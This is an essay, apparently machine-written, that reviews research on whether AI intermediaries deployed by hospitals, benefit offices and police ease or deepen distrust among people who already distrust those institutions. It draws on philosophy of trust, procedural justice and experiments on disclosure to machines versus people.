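# Do AI Intermediaries Erode or Rebuild Trust Among People Who Distrust Institutions?

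## AI intermediaries, institutions and the people who distrust them

An AI intermediary is an AI system that deals with the public for an institution by talking with people, making decisions about them or enforcing rules on them. Hospitals, benefit offices and police forces increasingly use these systems in place of receptionists, caseworkers and officers, and many of the people who encounter them already distrust the institution. Researchers disagree about whether the systems ease that distrust or harden it. Some argue that people who expect contempt from officials speak more freely to a machine, or expect a fairer decision from it, because a machine feels no contempt for them. Others argue that people take the machine as a sign that the institution does not care enough to send a person. There is evidence for both views, and how far they conflict depends on the kind of system and on what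 people mean when they say that trust has changed.

### Systems that talk, decide or enforce

AI intermediaries can talk to people, make decisions about them or enforce the law. Bobbi, a chatbot, answers non-emergency questions for English police forces. Amsterdam piloted Smart Check to flag welfare applications for closer investigation. A caseworker did the investigating, but the flag was already a decision about the applicant. In parts of Australia, roadside cameras use image recognition to catch drivers holding a phone.

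Findings about one kind of AI intermediary do not carry over to the others, because people's positions differ. Someone typing to a chatbot chooses what to reveal and can leave at any time. An applicant scored by a model may never learn that one was used, and cares mainly about the result and how to contest it. A driver passing a camera does not talk to the system and cannot opt out. If people admit more drinking to a chatbot than to a nurse, it does not follow that they would accept a machine's refusal of a benefit. Some systems combine two kinds, as when a chatbot collects a claimant's answers and passes them to a scoring model that decides the claim. The claimant sees only the chatbot.

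*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that people judge AI differently in settings they associate with care, such as healthcare, than in settings they associate with control, such as policing.

### Where the distrust comes from

Institutional distrust is the expectation that an institution will act against one's interests or ignore them. A person who has never dealt with a benefit office may have no view of it, and so neither trust nor distrust it. People distrust institutions for several reasons, and an AI system can do more about some of them than about others.

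Personal experience is the obvious one. In a 2023 US survey, Gonzalez-Barrera, Hamel and colleagues (2024), in *KFF Survey on Racism, Discrimination and Health*, asked people whether a health care provider had treated them unfairly or with disrespect in the past three years. About half of those who said yes trusted providers to do right by them and their community all or most of the time, against about three-quarters of everyone else. (The arrow may run both ways: a patient who expects disrespect will notice more of it.)

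A person can also distrust an institution because of what it has done to people like them. In the same survey, among adults who reported no unfair treatment of their own, 46% of Black adults called racism a major problem in US health care, compared with 25% of White adults. Among Black adults who did report unfair treatment, the figure was 74%. Many Black Americans therefore hold this view without reporting unfair treatment themselves, though it is more common among those who do. The view is close to what researchers call medical mistrust, the belief that doctors and health systems treat one's group worse or do not have its interests at heart.

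Political outlook affects trust differently, and its effect can change quickly. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions of Gallup's annual poll, as the presidency changed hands, Republicans' confidence in the police rose 18 points to 80% while Democrats' fell 16 points to 29% (Deseret News, 2025). Officers' treatment of either party's voters is unlikely to have changed that much within a year. In the June 2026 edition, Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*, the parties were still 45 points apart on the police but much closer on the medical system.

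Party and race interact. Gonzalez-Barrera and colleagues found that 74% of White Democrats and 23% of White Republicans saw racism as a major problem in policing, compared with 77% of Black Democrats and 64% of Black Republicans. Views of the police therefore go with party for many White Americans but mostly not for Black Americans, so a police force that hopes to win people over with a better chatbot is dealing with two different kinds of sceptic.

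Some benefit claimants also fear sanctions. In Britain, a sanction means that the Department for Work and Pensions stops or limits a person's benefit payments because they have not met the terms of their claim. According to a Big Issue article on the report *From Stigma to Support*, claimants fear, sometimes with reason, that an assessor will take their support away, so they cannot talk openly about the circumstances the assessor needs to understand. Researchers quoted in the University of Bristol's *Engagement with the benefits system drives people into debt* found that the system treated many claimants with suspicion, particularly those with health conditions or disabilities. The charity Turn2us linked stigma and complexity to delayed claims and lower trust.

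People can have this kind of fear without thinking badly of the official. A courteous, competent assessor can still stop a payment, and a patient may like a doctor and still worry about who will see a note on drug use. A machine could make the conversation less embarrassing without changing the penalty.

### How much trust there is to begin with

The figures below come from different questions in different years, so the rows are not a ranking. Gallup (2026) asked how much confidence people had in each institution and counted those who answered "a great deal" or "quite a lot". Gonzalez-Barrera and colleagues counted people who trusted an institution to do what is right all or most of the time. The British figures come from a survey of 5,001 adults commissioned by the Department for Work and Pensions (2026). The figures on local police come from Gallup's *Racial Divide on Policing Narrows 5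 Years After Floyd Death*.

| What people rated | Everyone | By group |
|---|---|---|
| The medical system, US, June 2026 (Gallup) | 28% | Small gap by party |
| Doctors and other providers, US, 2023 (Gonzalez-Barrera and colleagues) | About 70% | Black adults with darker skin 64%, with lighter skin 75% |
| Benefits agency: paying accurately, UK, late 2025 (Department for Work and Pensions) | 56% | Recent "customers" 66% |
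| Benefits agency: applying sanctions accurately, UK, late 2025 (Department for Work and Pensions) | 53% | Recent "customers" 65% |
| The police, US, June 2026 (Gallup) | 45% | 45-point gap by party |
| The police, US, 2023 (Gonzalez-Barrera and colleagues) | About two-thirds | Black adults 45%; about 20% of Black adults reporting recent police mistreatment of themselves or family |
| Local police, US, 2024 (Gallup) | 74% | Black adults 64%, White adults 77% |

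Confidence in the medical system is at a record low, according to Axios' *America's trust in institutions keeps tanking* (2026), yet a large majority trusted doctors in 2023. Three years of decline probably don't explain such a wide gap. People seem to judge "the system" separately from their own doctor. They seem to make a similar distinction with the police. Gallup (2021) found that 27% of Black Americans had confidence in "the police", but at least 55% of Black adults responded positively each time it asked about their local force between 2021 and 2024. This distinction matters for AI because patients may see a hospital's chatbot as more like the system than like their own doctor.

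In the British figures, people who had recently dealt with the benefits agency trusted it more than the public did. This is weak evidence that contact builds trust among claimants, the people most exposed to a sanction, because the agency's "customers" also include employers, advisers and people helping a relative. Only 45% of customers were claiming a benefit other than the State Pension. Among customers who doubted that they would get helpful support, the most common reason was a bad experience (29%). Among doubters in the whole sample, 22% had heard from others that the agency was unhelpful, and 25% had never needed to ask. A good deal of distrust spreads by word of mouth, and an agency cannot remove it by improving appointments.

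The American slump in confidence is not universal. Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026), which draws on two decades of surveys in more than 140 countries, reports that median confidence in courts, banks, elections and the military is higher than it was 20 years ago.

### Trust, reliance and distrust

Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance, which is using or depending on something. The distinction is important when people cannot avoid dealing with an office. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), gave the example of a shop where someone has poisoned the food. People may have to keep buying there. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," Baier wrote. They now rely on the shopkeeper's concern for profit, or the poisoner's fear of the new security guard. For Baier, trust is reliance on another's good will, which means accepting that the other could do harm but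 not expecting it.

Heavy use of a service does not show that people trust it, because they may only be relying on it. The difference is whether they would have reason to feel betrayed if it failed them. Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one morning, they would have had reason to be disappointed, but not to feel betrayed. The same is true of a claimant who counts on a monthly payment because the law requires it, or because the office fears losing at a tribunal.

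Baier also treated trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with C. A patient may trust a clinic with a blood sample but not with the knowledge of a drug habit. A survey question about "trust in hospitals" leaves out what the hospital is trusted with.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* collects the main objections to defining trust as reliance on good will. We trust strangers without assuming that they wish us well, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. The definition fits distrust even less well, because it implies that distrust is an expectation of ill will, yet people distrust the careless as well as the malicious.

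Katherine Hawley, the philosopher who pressed this last point in 2014, explained trust in terms of commitment rather than motive. On her account, we trust people to do something when we believe they have a commitment to do it and rely on them to meet it, and we distrust them when we believe they have the commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. Without a commitment, there is neither trust nor distrust. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives the example of a doctor who never undertook to prescribe opioids. Suggesting another treatment gives the patient no reason to distrust the doctor, but failing to work for the patient's health does. Commitments can be unspoken and can come with a role, so a benefit office has a commitment to pay what the law provides, whether or not any official feels kindly about it.

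Hawley's account needs some adjusting to fit institutions, because it makes distrust a form of non-reliance, and a claimant with no other income has to keep relying on the benefit office. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz instead describes distrust as a tendency to withdraw from reliance or vulnerability. According to the encyclopedia's entry, people forced to rely on someone they distrust still try to keep that party at a safe distance. In a benefit office or a clinic, they would give short answers and leave out facts. In D'Cruz's counterexample to Hawley, a financier who bets that borrowers will default believes they are committed to paying and does not rely on them to pay, but hardly distrusts them. The financier profits from the default, whereas a claimant would be hurt by the office's failure, and that exposure to harm seems to be part of what makes the attitude distrust.

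It makes sense to define institutional distrust by what people expect from institutions, however they act on that expectation. The definition should include expecting neglect as well as hostility. Meena Krishnamurthy, drawing on Martin Luther King Jr.'s writings about white moderates, describes distrust as a confident belief that others will not act justly, whether because of fear, ignorance or something else.

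Hawley (2017) doubted that the distinction between trusting and merely relying applies to groups. If that is right, the public may need reliable offices and trustworthy officials, and "trust in the police" is a loose way of asking for both. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, replies that organisations do make commitments and can act on them, and that we can distinguish trusting an institution from merely relying on it. A corrupt politician, for example, can rely on the courts to fail without trusting them. Bennett's reply seems good enough for hospitals and benefit agencies, which publish their commitments and are legally accountable for them.

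It is less obvious that trust, as Baier and Hawley describe it, extends to a chatbot. If a clinic's chatbot displays a promise of confidentiality, the clinic is making that promise and will keep or break it. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) similarly compares chatbots to skilled salespeople whose objectives the deploying organisation sets. In Baier's and Hawley's terms, people mostly rely on the tool and trust, or distrust, whoever runs it. Survey researchers still speak of "trust in AI", which is harmless if they mean an expectation that the tool will work properly and that nobody will use it against its user.

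Unlike these attitudes, trustworthiness is a property of the institution or system itself. An institution or system is trustworthy if it is competent, honest and well disposed enough to deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Gulati and Oliver argue that people's trust in a chatbot easily differs from its trustworthiness. Fluent, prompt, confident answers make people trust a system regardless of its merits. Candour about error rates or data use, which a trustworthy operator owes its users, could make them trust it less.

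### Fairness in how a decision comes about

Much of the research on AI and officials borrows its measures from the social psychologist Tom Tyler, whose *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) drew on interviews with Chicago residents about their dealings with police and courts. His main finding was that people judge an authority largely by how it treats them, and will often accept a decision that goes against them if they think the procedure was fair. Researchers call this procedural justice, and it has four elements.

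Voice is the chance to give one's side before the authority decides. Neutrality means that the authority applies the same rules to everyone, bases its decisions on facts and makes them openly. Respect means treating people courteously and with regard for their dignity and rights. The fourth element, motives, is whether the person believes the authority is sincerely trying to do right by them.

An encounter can score well on one element and badly on another. An officer who has already half written a ticket may still hear out the driver's whole explanation, which gives the driver a voice but not much hope of neutrality. A caseworker may apply the rules consistently but show little respect, never looking up from the desk. Motives are the hardest element to observe, and people infer them from the other three and from what they already believe about the institution. This element also connects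 Tyler's psychology to Baier's idea of good will. It is the oddest one to judge when dealing with a machine, because the machine has no concern for anyone and the person has to guess at the motives of whoever installed it.

### Trust in the tool, trust in the institution, willingness to use the service

When an institution introduces an AI intermediary, people's trust in the tool, their trust in the institution, and their willingness to use the service can each rise or fall. Using the service includes disclosure, which means sharing sensitive information about oneself. These three things can move in different directions, but researchers often fail to separate them. The papers that Biały and colleagues reviewed used the word "trust" more than 100 times each on average, although only about a tenth were specifically about trust. Biały and colleagues distinguish trust from acceptance, meaning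 a willingness to use AI, and note that the literature often treats such terms as interchangeable.

A patient might tell a clinic's chatbot about using heroin only because they believe nobody reads the transcripts. They are willing to use the service, so a study that counted disclosures would record a success. But they have little trust in the clinic, which is why they told the chatbot and not the nurse. Whether they trust the chatbot is less clear. They expect it not to pass anything on, but that is a guess about where the data goes. Like confidence in a locked drawer, it doesn't depend on anyone's good will.

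A nurse might read the transcript and bring it up at the next appointment. If the clinic had promised that staff would not see it, it has broken its promise, and the patient can fairly feel betrayed. If the patient had only assumed this, the clinic has broken no promise, but the patient will probably say less next time. If nobody reads the transcript, the belief that got the patient to talk is true, but the doctor keeps prescribing without knowing about the heroin, and talking does the patient little good beyond whatever advice the chatbot can give.

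A second patient might type the same sentence hoping the doctor will see it and adjust a prescription. The two transcripts would be identical, so a researcher would have to ask both patients about the clinic, or change what they believe about who reads their answers and see which of them stops answering that way.

An AI intermediary erodes trust if contact with it leaves people expecting more strongly that the institution will act against their interests or ignore them. It rebuilds trust if that expectation weakens, and if the change outlasts the encounter and carries over to situations without the AI, as when the patient tells the doctor directly the following month. Testing either claim requires a comparison with similar people served by a human official. Average confidence in American institutions has stayed below 30% for five years running, according to Gallup, and where trust in an institution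 is already falling, a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the decline to the AI. Increased trust can also be undeserved, as when people trust a benefit office more after it installs a charming chatbot, even though the office treats them exactly as it did before.

A preference for the machine over the official may be substitution, which means preferring a machine because one distrusts the human it would replace. It is neither erosion nor rebuilding of trust, because it only ranks the two. A claimant who would rate the caseworker two out of ten for fairness and the algorithm four prefers the algorithm but trusts neither. If the caseworker's rating drops to one, the preference grows stronger even though nothing has improved. The preference would turn into trust in the institution only if the claimant credited the office with the machine's better conduct. This is trust transfer,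 the carrying over of trust or distrust between an institution and its AI system, and asking people which of the two they would rather deal with does not measure it.

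## Why some people tell a machine more than a person, and when they stop

The hopeful case for AI intermediaries usually starts with disclosure. The argument goes like this:

1. People hide things from officials because they fear that the official will think less of them.
2. A machine does not think less of anyone, and people know this.
3. People therefore tell a machine more than they tell a person.
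4. A hospital or benefit office can therefore use a machine to reach people who distrust it.

Researchers have good evidence that people hide things out of embarrassment. Whether a machine relieves that embarrassment depends on the kind of machine and who is talking to it. The argument that people will tell a machine more is weakest for those who distrust an institution, because they often fear what it will do with their answers, and replacing a human interviewer with a machine does not change that.

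### What people hold back

Survey researchers were looking for ways to get honest answers long before chatbots. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) describes one of the older techniques, in which an interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know that someone will open the envelope later. They seem to hold back because of how the person in front of them might react.

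*Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, a meta-analysis of experiments with 125,672 respondents in total, found that people filling in a survey themselves admitted to more socially undesirable behaviour on a computer than on paper. The gap was widest for the most sensitive behaviour and for people who took the survey individually.

People with particular reason to worry about a stranger's reaction seem to value the privacy of answering to a machine. Health researchers often use audio computer interviews, in which a recorded voice reads out the questions and the respondent enters the answers. In *Comparison of Audio Computer Assisted Self-Interview and Face-To-Face Interview Methods*, 94 Nigerian men who had sex with men or injected drugs rated one of these interviews. Of these men, 47% liked the privacy most, and 97% would use the method again. In *Perceptions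 of Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interviewing (ACASI) among Women*, American women with HIV also found the computer more private, but a 30-year-old from Chicago disliked being unable to explain why she had answered yes, which left her with less of what Tyler calls voice.

### An interviewer with nobody behind it

Gratch and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, wanted to combine privacy with conversation. Their virtual interviewer, an animated woman called Ellie, asks questions aloud, nods, and responds to bad news with phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that". They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a mock health screening. They told some that a computer ran Ellie by itself, and told the others that she was like a puppet, controlled by a colleague in another room who could see and hear them. Regardless of what people had been told, a hidden operator ran some of the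 interviews in each group and software ran the rest.

Afterwards, participants filled in questionnaires that measured how much they had feared the interviewer's bad opinion and how much they engaged in impression management, the habit of presenting oneself in a flattering light. People who believed a computer ran the interview averaged 16.54 for fear, against 18.61 for those who believed the operator ran it. Their averages for impression management were 56.29 and 59.76. Neither score depended on who was really in control, so the effect came from what people believed.

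The effects are modest. Researchers often express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Gratch and colleagues report 0.37 for impression management and 0.75 for fear, but their own averages and standard errors imply about 0.4 for fear.

A journal version of the experiment appeared the same year, and later writers usually cite it for the claim that people tell a machine more. It added some evidence about behaviour. In *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests*, Abrams (2014) reported for the university that people showed more intense signs of sadness on video when they thought only a computer was present. They also seemed more willing to disclose, but *Virtual Assistants are Unlikely to Reduce Patient Non-Disclosure* (Jorgenson, Ozkes and colleagues, 2024)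 puts the difference at only about half a point on a scale from −3 to +3.

The experiment compared the computer with a stranger who watched unseen from another room, so nobody talked to a human face to face. Jorgenson and colleagues suspect that people found this more awkward than an ordinary interview. If so, the experiment overstates the computer's advantage over an ordinary interviewer.

The exclusions matter more for the question of distrust. Gratch and colleagues dropped 94 of their 239 participants, most of them apparently for not believing what the experimenters had told them about who controlled Ellie. That is reasonable in a test of a belief's effects, but a clinic cannot drop the patients who suspect that someone is listening, and they are likely to be the ones who distrust the clinic.

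The benefit may also wear off. Gratch and colleagues cite work by Vardoulakis in which patients using a virtual human gave more flattering accounts of themselves over time, while those using a text-based system gave less flattering ones.

### Faces and conversation

Ellie's face may have made people disclose less. *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* (Lind and colleagues) reports a laboratory experiment with 235 people that compared four ways of asking sensitive questions: a human interviewer in person, a computer with only a voice, and two animated interviewers, one with a more mobile face. All four had the same person's voice. The researchers focused on the ten questions that people answered differently for the voice-only computer and the human, generally by admitting more to the computer. On most of these, people also admitted more to the voice-only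 computer than to either animated interviewer, though a computer ran those too.

So replacing the human with a computer was not enough if the computer still showed a face. Some of the voice-only computer's lead over the human could be chance, because the researchers chose those ten questions for the gap between the two. Still, like the envelope trick, the pattern suggests that people become guarded when something in front of them looks as though it might react.

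People can be less candid with a chatbot that converses well, just as they can with one that has a face. *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance* (Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues, 2018) compared a face-to-face interview, an online survey and several chatbots. Some of the chatbots gave stock replies whatever the person wrote, while others responded to the answer, so that someone who named *Saving Private Ryan* as a favourite film might get a remark about war movies. When asked about drinking, the sensitive topic in this study, students gave more socially acceptable answers to the chatbots that conversed better, and adding a face mattered less.

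Chatbots built on current language models converse far better than anything Schuetzler and colleagues could have tested, so by this reasoning people should be warier of them. But interviewees in the studies reviewed in *The Parallel Consultation* (2026) describe language models as free of judgment and feel safe sharing intimate thoughts and trauma with them. However, these interviewees had chosen a chatbot themselves, rather than being given one by a clinic or benefit office, and had kept using it. People who felt uncomfortable and stopped are less likely to appear in such interviews.

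The findings on appearance are also mixed. In *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (2023), people typing to a chatbot disclosed more, and in more depth, when it had a still, very human-looking image than when it had a less human one or none. Perhaps a still picture makes a chatbot seem friendly without making people feel watched.

*Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a discussion of conversational interfaces, concludes from earlier work that people often hold back because they see a risk or feel judged by the system itself. It also cites Sundar and Kim's finding that people disclose more to a machine the more firmly they believe that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. Someone who doubts this is likely to disclose less, and a bad history with an institution's computer systems is one reason to doubt it.

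### When people say more to a person

Several later experiments found more disclosure to humans. Laban, George and colleagues (2020), in *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech*, ran three, with 26, 27 and 61 people. Each participant answered questions from a person, a small humanoid robot and a voice assistant, in random order. The experimenter asked the questions in person and operated both devices, using the same script throughout. Overall, people disclosed more to the human. In the largest experiment, participants rated how much they had disclosed on a scale from 1 to 7, averaging 3.63 for the human, 3.26 for the robot and 2.98 for the voice assistant. The ratings followed the same order in the other two experiments.

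A label alone can change how much people tell a chatbot. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues in which 22 people chatted with two identical chatbots. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. People wrote more to Sam and found that conversation more comforting, even though most of them suspected that Sam was a chatbot too.

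These results conflict with the 2014 experiment less than they seem to. Laban and colleagues asked about student life or everyday experience, and Warren-Smith and colleagues asked about work, health, social life and personal goals. Ellie's questions included one about guilt. If people have little to be ashamed of, talking to a machine spares them little embarrassment, and they may talk more to someone who seems interested. The amount people say is also a poor guide to how much they reveal. A single "yes" to a question about drug use can reveal far more than five minutes of talk about coursework.

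That explanation does not cover the surveys about medical secrets. Jorgenson and colleagues asked American students to imagine giving their medical history to a new doctor's office. The 77 students in one survey preferred a doctor to a virtual assistant for most topics, but were close to neutral on average about social history, which covered sexual behaviour, drug use and other risks. The 144 students in another said they would be slightly more truthful with medical staff. The exception was sexual history, where they leaned towards the assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant.

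A 2026 experiment, *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues), was even less favourable to chatbots. It asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that led up to the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor by text chat and 3.85 with a chatbot. People felt no less inhibited with the chatbot than with either doctor.

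The gap between the chatbot and the doctor in person was sizeable (d = 0.59). The gap between the chatbot and the doctor by text was not statistically significant, so part of the reluctance may be about typing to a screen. But that second comparison is shaky because many participants who saw the doctor's messages evidently did not believe they came from a doctor. When asked to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they had chatted with a machine, the doctor-by-text group averaged 5.12, not far below the chatbot group's 5.92.

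These medical surveys all asked people to predict how they would behave. Someone may expect to be open with a doctor but then not mention their drinking at the appointment. The students were also comfortable confiding in doctors; in the survey of 77, nearly all the ratings of that comfort were above 4 out of 5. The wider literature is too small to settle the matter. *Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* (2025), a meta-analysis, narrowed 2,197 citations to 21 quantitative studies. It mainly examines what encourages people to disclose to health AI, not whether they would have told a person more.

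Averages may also hide two groups with opposite preferences. In Jorgenson and colleagues' survey, most answers were at the two ends of the scale, strongly favouring either the doctor or the assistant. According to *Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents*, some of Lind and colleagues' participants also had completely opposite feelings about the same animated interviewer, and those feelings were related to their willingness to disclose sensitive information.

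Socially anxious people are probably among those who tell a machine more than a person. *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure* (2010) concluded that virtual humans can draw more out of them than human interviewers can. This may not apply to people who distrust institutions, because they have a different problem. An anxious person worries about what the interviewer thinks, but someone who distrusts the benefit office may not care about that and may worry a great deal about what the interviewer writes down.

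### Fear of judgment and fear of consequences

A patient with a rash in an embarrassing place might find it easier to tell a machine than a doctor, even though the doctor would do nothing worse than prescribe a cream. A benefits claimant with a bad back who sometimes carries shopping up two flights of stairs has a different reason to keep quiet. There is nothing shameful in carrying the shopping, but mentioning it at an assessment could cost the claimant money. Telling a machine instead doesn't help if the remark goes into the same file.

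The 2014 experiment could not test for fear of consequences, because Gratch and colleagues told both groups that the system preserved their anonymity. Any fear people had of the operator in the other room was therefore not about official consequences, such as a letter from the benefit office.

US service members returning from deployment have more at stake, because they fill in a health assessment that goes on their military record. Many worry that they will lose postings or security clearances if they admit to symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) compared three ways of asking National Guard members about the same three symptoms after a year in Afghanistan: the official form, an anonymous version on a computer, and a conversation with a virtual interviewer. The researchers promised that nobody would observe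 the conversation and that no recording would leave the research team. A second study, of current service members and veterans, left out the official form.

| Average number of symptoms reported, out of three | Official form | Anonymous form | Virtual interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 National Guard members | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 126 service members and veterans | Not used | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| Those among the 126 with milder symptoms on a separate checklist | Not used | 0.17 | 0.53 |
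| Those among the 126 with more severe symptoms on that checklist | Not used | 1.95 | 1.92 |

The National Guard members reported three times as many symptoms to the virtual interviewer as on the official form, but the interviewer also asked the questions differently. The form took yes-or-no answers, while the interviewer invited people to talk about bad dreams or times when they felt jumpy, and two coders decided whether each answer counted as a yes. When Lucas and colleagues used the same wording for both formats in the second study, the overall gap shrank and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). Only people with milder symptoms reported more to the interviewer. They may have been hiding something on the form, or they may have thought their bad dreams were not worth a "yes" and mentioned them only because the interviewer got them talking. In both studies, everyone also filled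 in the anonymous form before meeting the virtual interviewer, so they had already had time to think about the questions.

Among the 24 National Guard members, taking away the official record made almost no difference (0.25 symptoms against 0.33). With so few people, this is only weak evidence against the idea that soldiers fear consequences, and bigger studies did find a difference. In earlier American research that Lucas and colleagues cite, soldiers who answered the assessment anonymously reported two to four times the level of mental health symptoms found on the official forms.

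Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, found something similar without any machine. They gave questionnaires to 611 British troops in Iraq. About half of the forms asked for a name, service number and address, and the rest were anonymous. The researchers assured everyone that commanders would not see individual answers. Even so, 4.8% of those with the anonymous form (15 people) reported symptoms of probable PTSD, compared with 1.7% of those who had to identify themselves (5 people).

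Embarrassment could still explain some of this. People with the anonymous form were more likely to agree that seeking help would make them look weak (47%, against 34% with the named form). About 41% of each group agreed that it would affect their career. Soldiers who give their names risk both shame and a blocked promotion, and comparing named and anonymous forms cannot separate the effects of the two.

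In Lucas and colleagues' second study, active-duty members, who still had military careers to lose, reported an average of 0.16 symptoms, compared with 1.27 for veterans. The virtual interviewer did not significantly narrow that gap. The veterans may have had more symptoms, and the active-duty group seems to have been small. Still, we would expect this pattern if talking to a machine does little to get people to disclose more when they are worried about their jobs.

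Lucas and colleagues did not test a virtual interviewer whose findings went on the soldier's official record. That would be the closest parallel to an AI intermediary, because an institution usually has to keep the answers to act on them. A clinic that takes self-referrals through a chatbot, as some NHS mental health services do, needs to know what patients said. The interviewer could instead give soldiers anonymous feedback on their risk and let them decide whether to seek help. Some might then get treatment they would otherwise have avoided, but the army would not learn who was ill unless they came forward.

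Jorgenson and colleagues suggest that people may see talking to a virtual assistant as "just a roundabout way of telling a doctor or nurse". In their survey of 144 students, half imagined a visit to their own new doctor, and half imagined a compulsory check-up for a new employer, who could fire them for inaccurate answers. The scenario made no detectable difference to how truthful the students expected to be or whether they preferred the assistant. But the imaginary employer also promised not to punish illness, so honesty was the safe choice, whereas many benefit claimants fear they will lose their benefit if they answer honestly.

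People also judge a machine more harshly than a nurse for acting on what a patient disclosed. Jorgenson and colleagues had 300 Americans read about Robert, an elderly patient whose answers suggested an abusive relationship, a contagious illness or a risk of suicide. In each case, a nurse or a virtual assistant reported the matter or sought outside help. Readers rated the action about one point less ethical on a seven-point scale when the assistant took it. They associated the nurse more with care and protection, and the assistant more with fairness and impartiality.

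*Detroiters cautious about government use of AI, U-M survey finds* (Ford School of Public Policy, 2026) reports that 64% of Detroit residents would not allow access to their personal data in government records to make a new AI tool more accurate, while 22% would and 14% did not know. The survey reached more than 2,100 residents between August and October 2025, and the results were weighted to match the city's population.

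The question concerned existing records, so it does not show how many Detroiters would confide in a city chatbot. It is also unclear how many would have refused a human analyst. But nobody would have had to tell an interviewer anything new, so the refusals more likely reflect concern about the tool, or about what the city might do with the data, than shyness. Only 34% supported using AI to help residents find government resources, one of the least risky jobs an AI intermediary could do. For people with these worries, the rules on who may see a conversation probably matter more than whether the interviewer has a face.

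### Telling without trusting

Making disclosure safer also makes it weaker evidence of trust. A soldier who reports nightmares in an anonymous interview does not have to count on the army's good will, because the army cannot trace the answer. The soldier does have to count on the researchers to keep their promise, so there may be some trust in them. Someone who reports the same nightmares on the official form, knowing where it goes, seems to trust the army in Baier's sense. (Or the nightmares have become so bad that the soldier needs treatment whatever it costs.)

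The experiments give little reason to treat disclosure as a measure of trust. In Warren-Smith and colleagues' study, participants wrote more to Sam than to Chatbot D12, but according to Dolan, they did not rate Sam as significantly more trustworthy, and they found D12 slightly friendlier. With 22 people, the study could easily have missed a small difference in trust. Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they collected no data on trust.

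Silence is hard to interpret because it can come from embarrassment as well as distrust. A patient may be sure that a doctor is competent, discreet and well-meaning, and still be too embarrassed to mention a sexual infection. A chatbot that gets this patient to talk is useful, but it has not repaired any trust, because the patient never distrusted the doctor.

People may also tell a machine things they don't go on to tell a person. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a 2026 survey of Polish adults recruited through social media, most of those who had used generative AI before seeing a doctor said they had not told the doctor about it. The reasons they chose most often were fear of a negative reaction and reluctance to undermine the doctor's authority. The sample was not representative, and the researchers could not confirm that every respondent had gone on to see a doctor. If the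 pattern is real, AI gave these patients a place to ask questions but also added to what they kept from their doctors.

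## When a machine looks fairer than the official it replaces

Some AI intermediaries flag applications, rank patients or issue fines. People who expect officials to be prejudiced might want a machine to do these jobs even if they have nothing embarrassing to hide. This is the substitution argument:

1. The official who would decide a person's case may be prejudiced against people like them.
2. A machine applies one rule to everyone.
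3. Someone who expects prejudice should therefore prefer the machine.

Replacing an official with a machine that applies one rule to everyone is an improvement only if the rule is decent. People also lose the help a sympathetic official might have given them, such as overlooking a late form, because that help depends on the same discretion that allows unfair treatment.

### Three reasons to choose the machine

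In the substitution argument, a claimant might pick a machine over a caseworker because they expect it to be impartial, giving the same answer to anyone with the same facts. If impartiality is what matters to people, they should favour the machine most when an official has room to discriminate, and less when the official cannot tell who they are.

A claimant may instead want to avoid a clerk who could sneer at them or ask for a bribe, even if they expect the same decision either way. A paper form might suit them just as well as a machine. *Trusting Humans or Bots?* (2025), a study of Chinese government chatbots, cites research by Castelo suggesting that people who see more corruption in government may prefer AI services to avoid such encounters.

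Or the claimant may think the official is slow or badly trained and not think much of the machine either, in which case a better official would satisfy them.

A study can help separate these reasons by changing one thing, such as whether the official can discriminate, and seeing whether people's preference changes. Just asking people which decision-maker they prefer does not separate the reasons.

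### Telling people about prejudice

In *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (2021), Bigman, Yam and colleagues asked 1,060 Americans, about half Black and half white, to imagine being severely short of breath during the COVID-19 pandemic. Two nearby hospitals were running low on supplies. At one, a doctor decided which patients got priority, and at the other an algorithm did. People rated where they would go on a scale from 1 (definitely the doctor's hospital) to 5 (definitely the algorithm's).

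Before answering, a randomly chosen group read that African Americans made up 33% of Chicago's population but 72% of its COVID-19 deaths. They also read that there was some evidence that white doctors tend to under-diagnose African American patients.

Among people who had not read about the disparity, Black participants averaged 2.02 and white participants 2.06, so both groups preferred the doctor by about the same margin. This fits poorly with the substitution argument. Gonzalez-Barrera and colleagues found that many Black Americans already see racism as a major problem in health care, and one might expect that view to affect their choice without a reminder. Reading about the disparity raised the average to 3.09 for Black participants and 2.40 for white participants.

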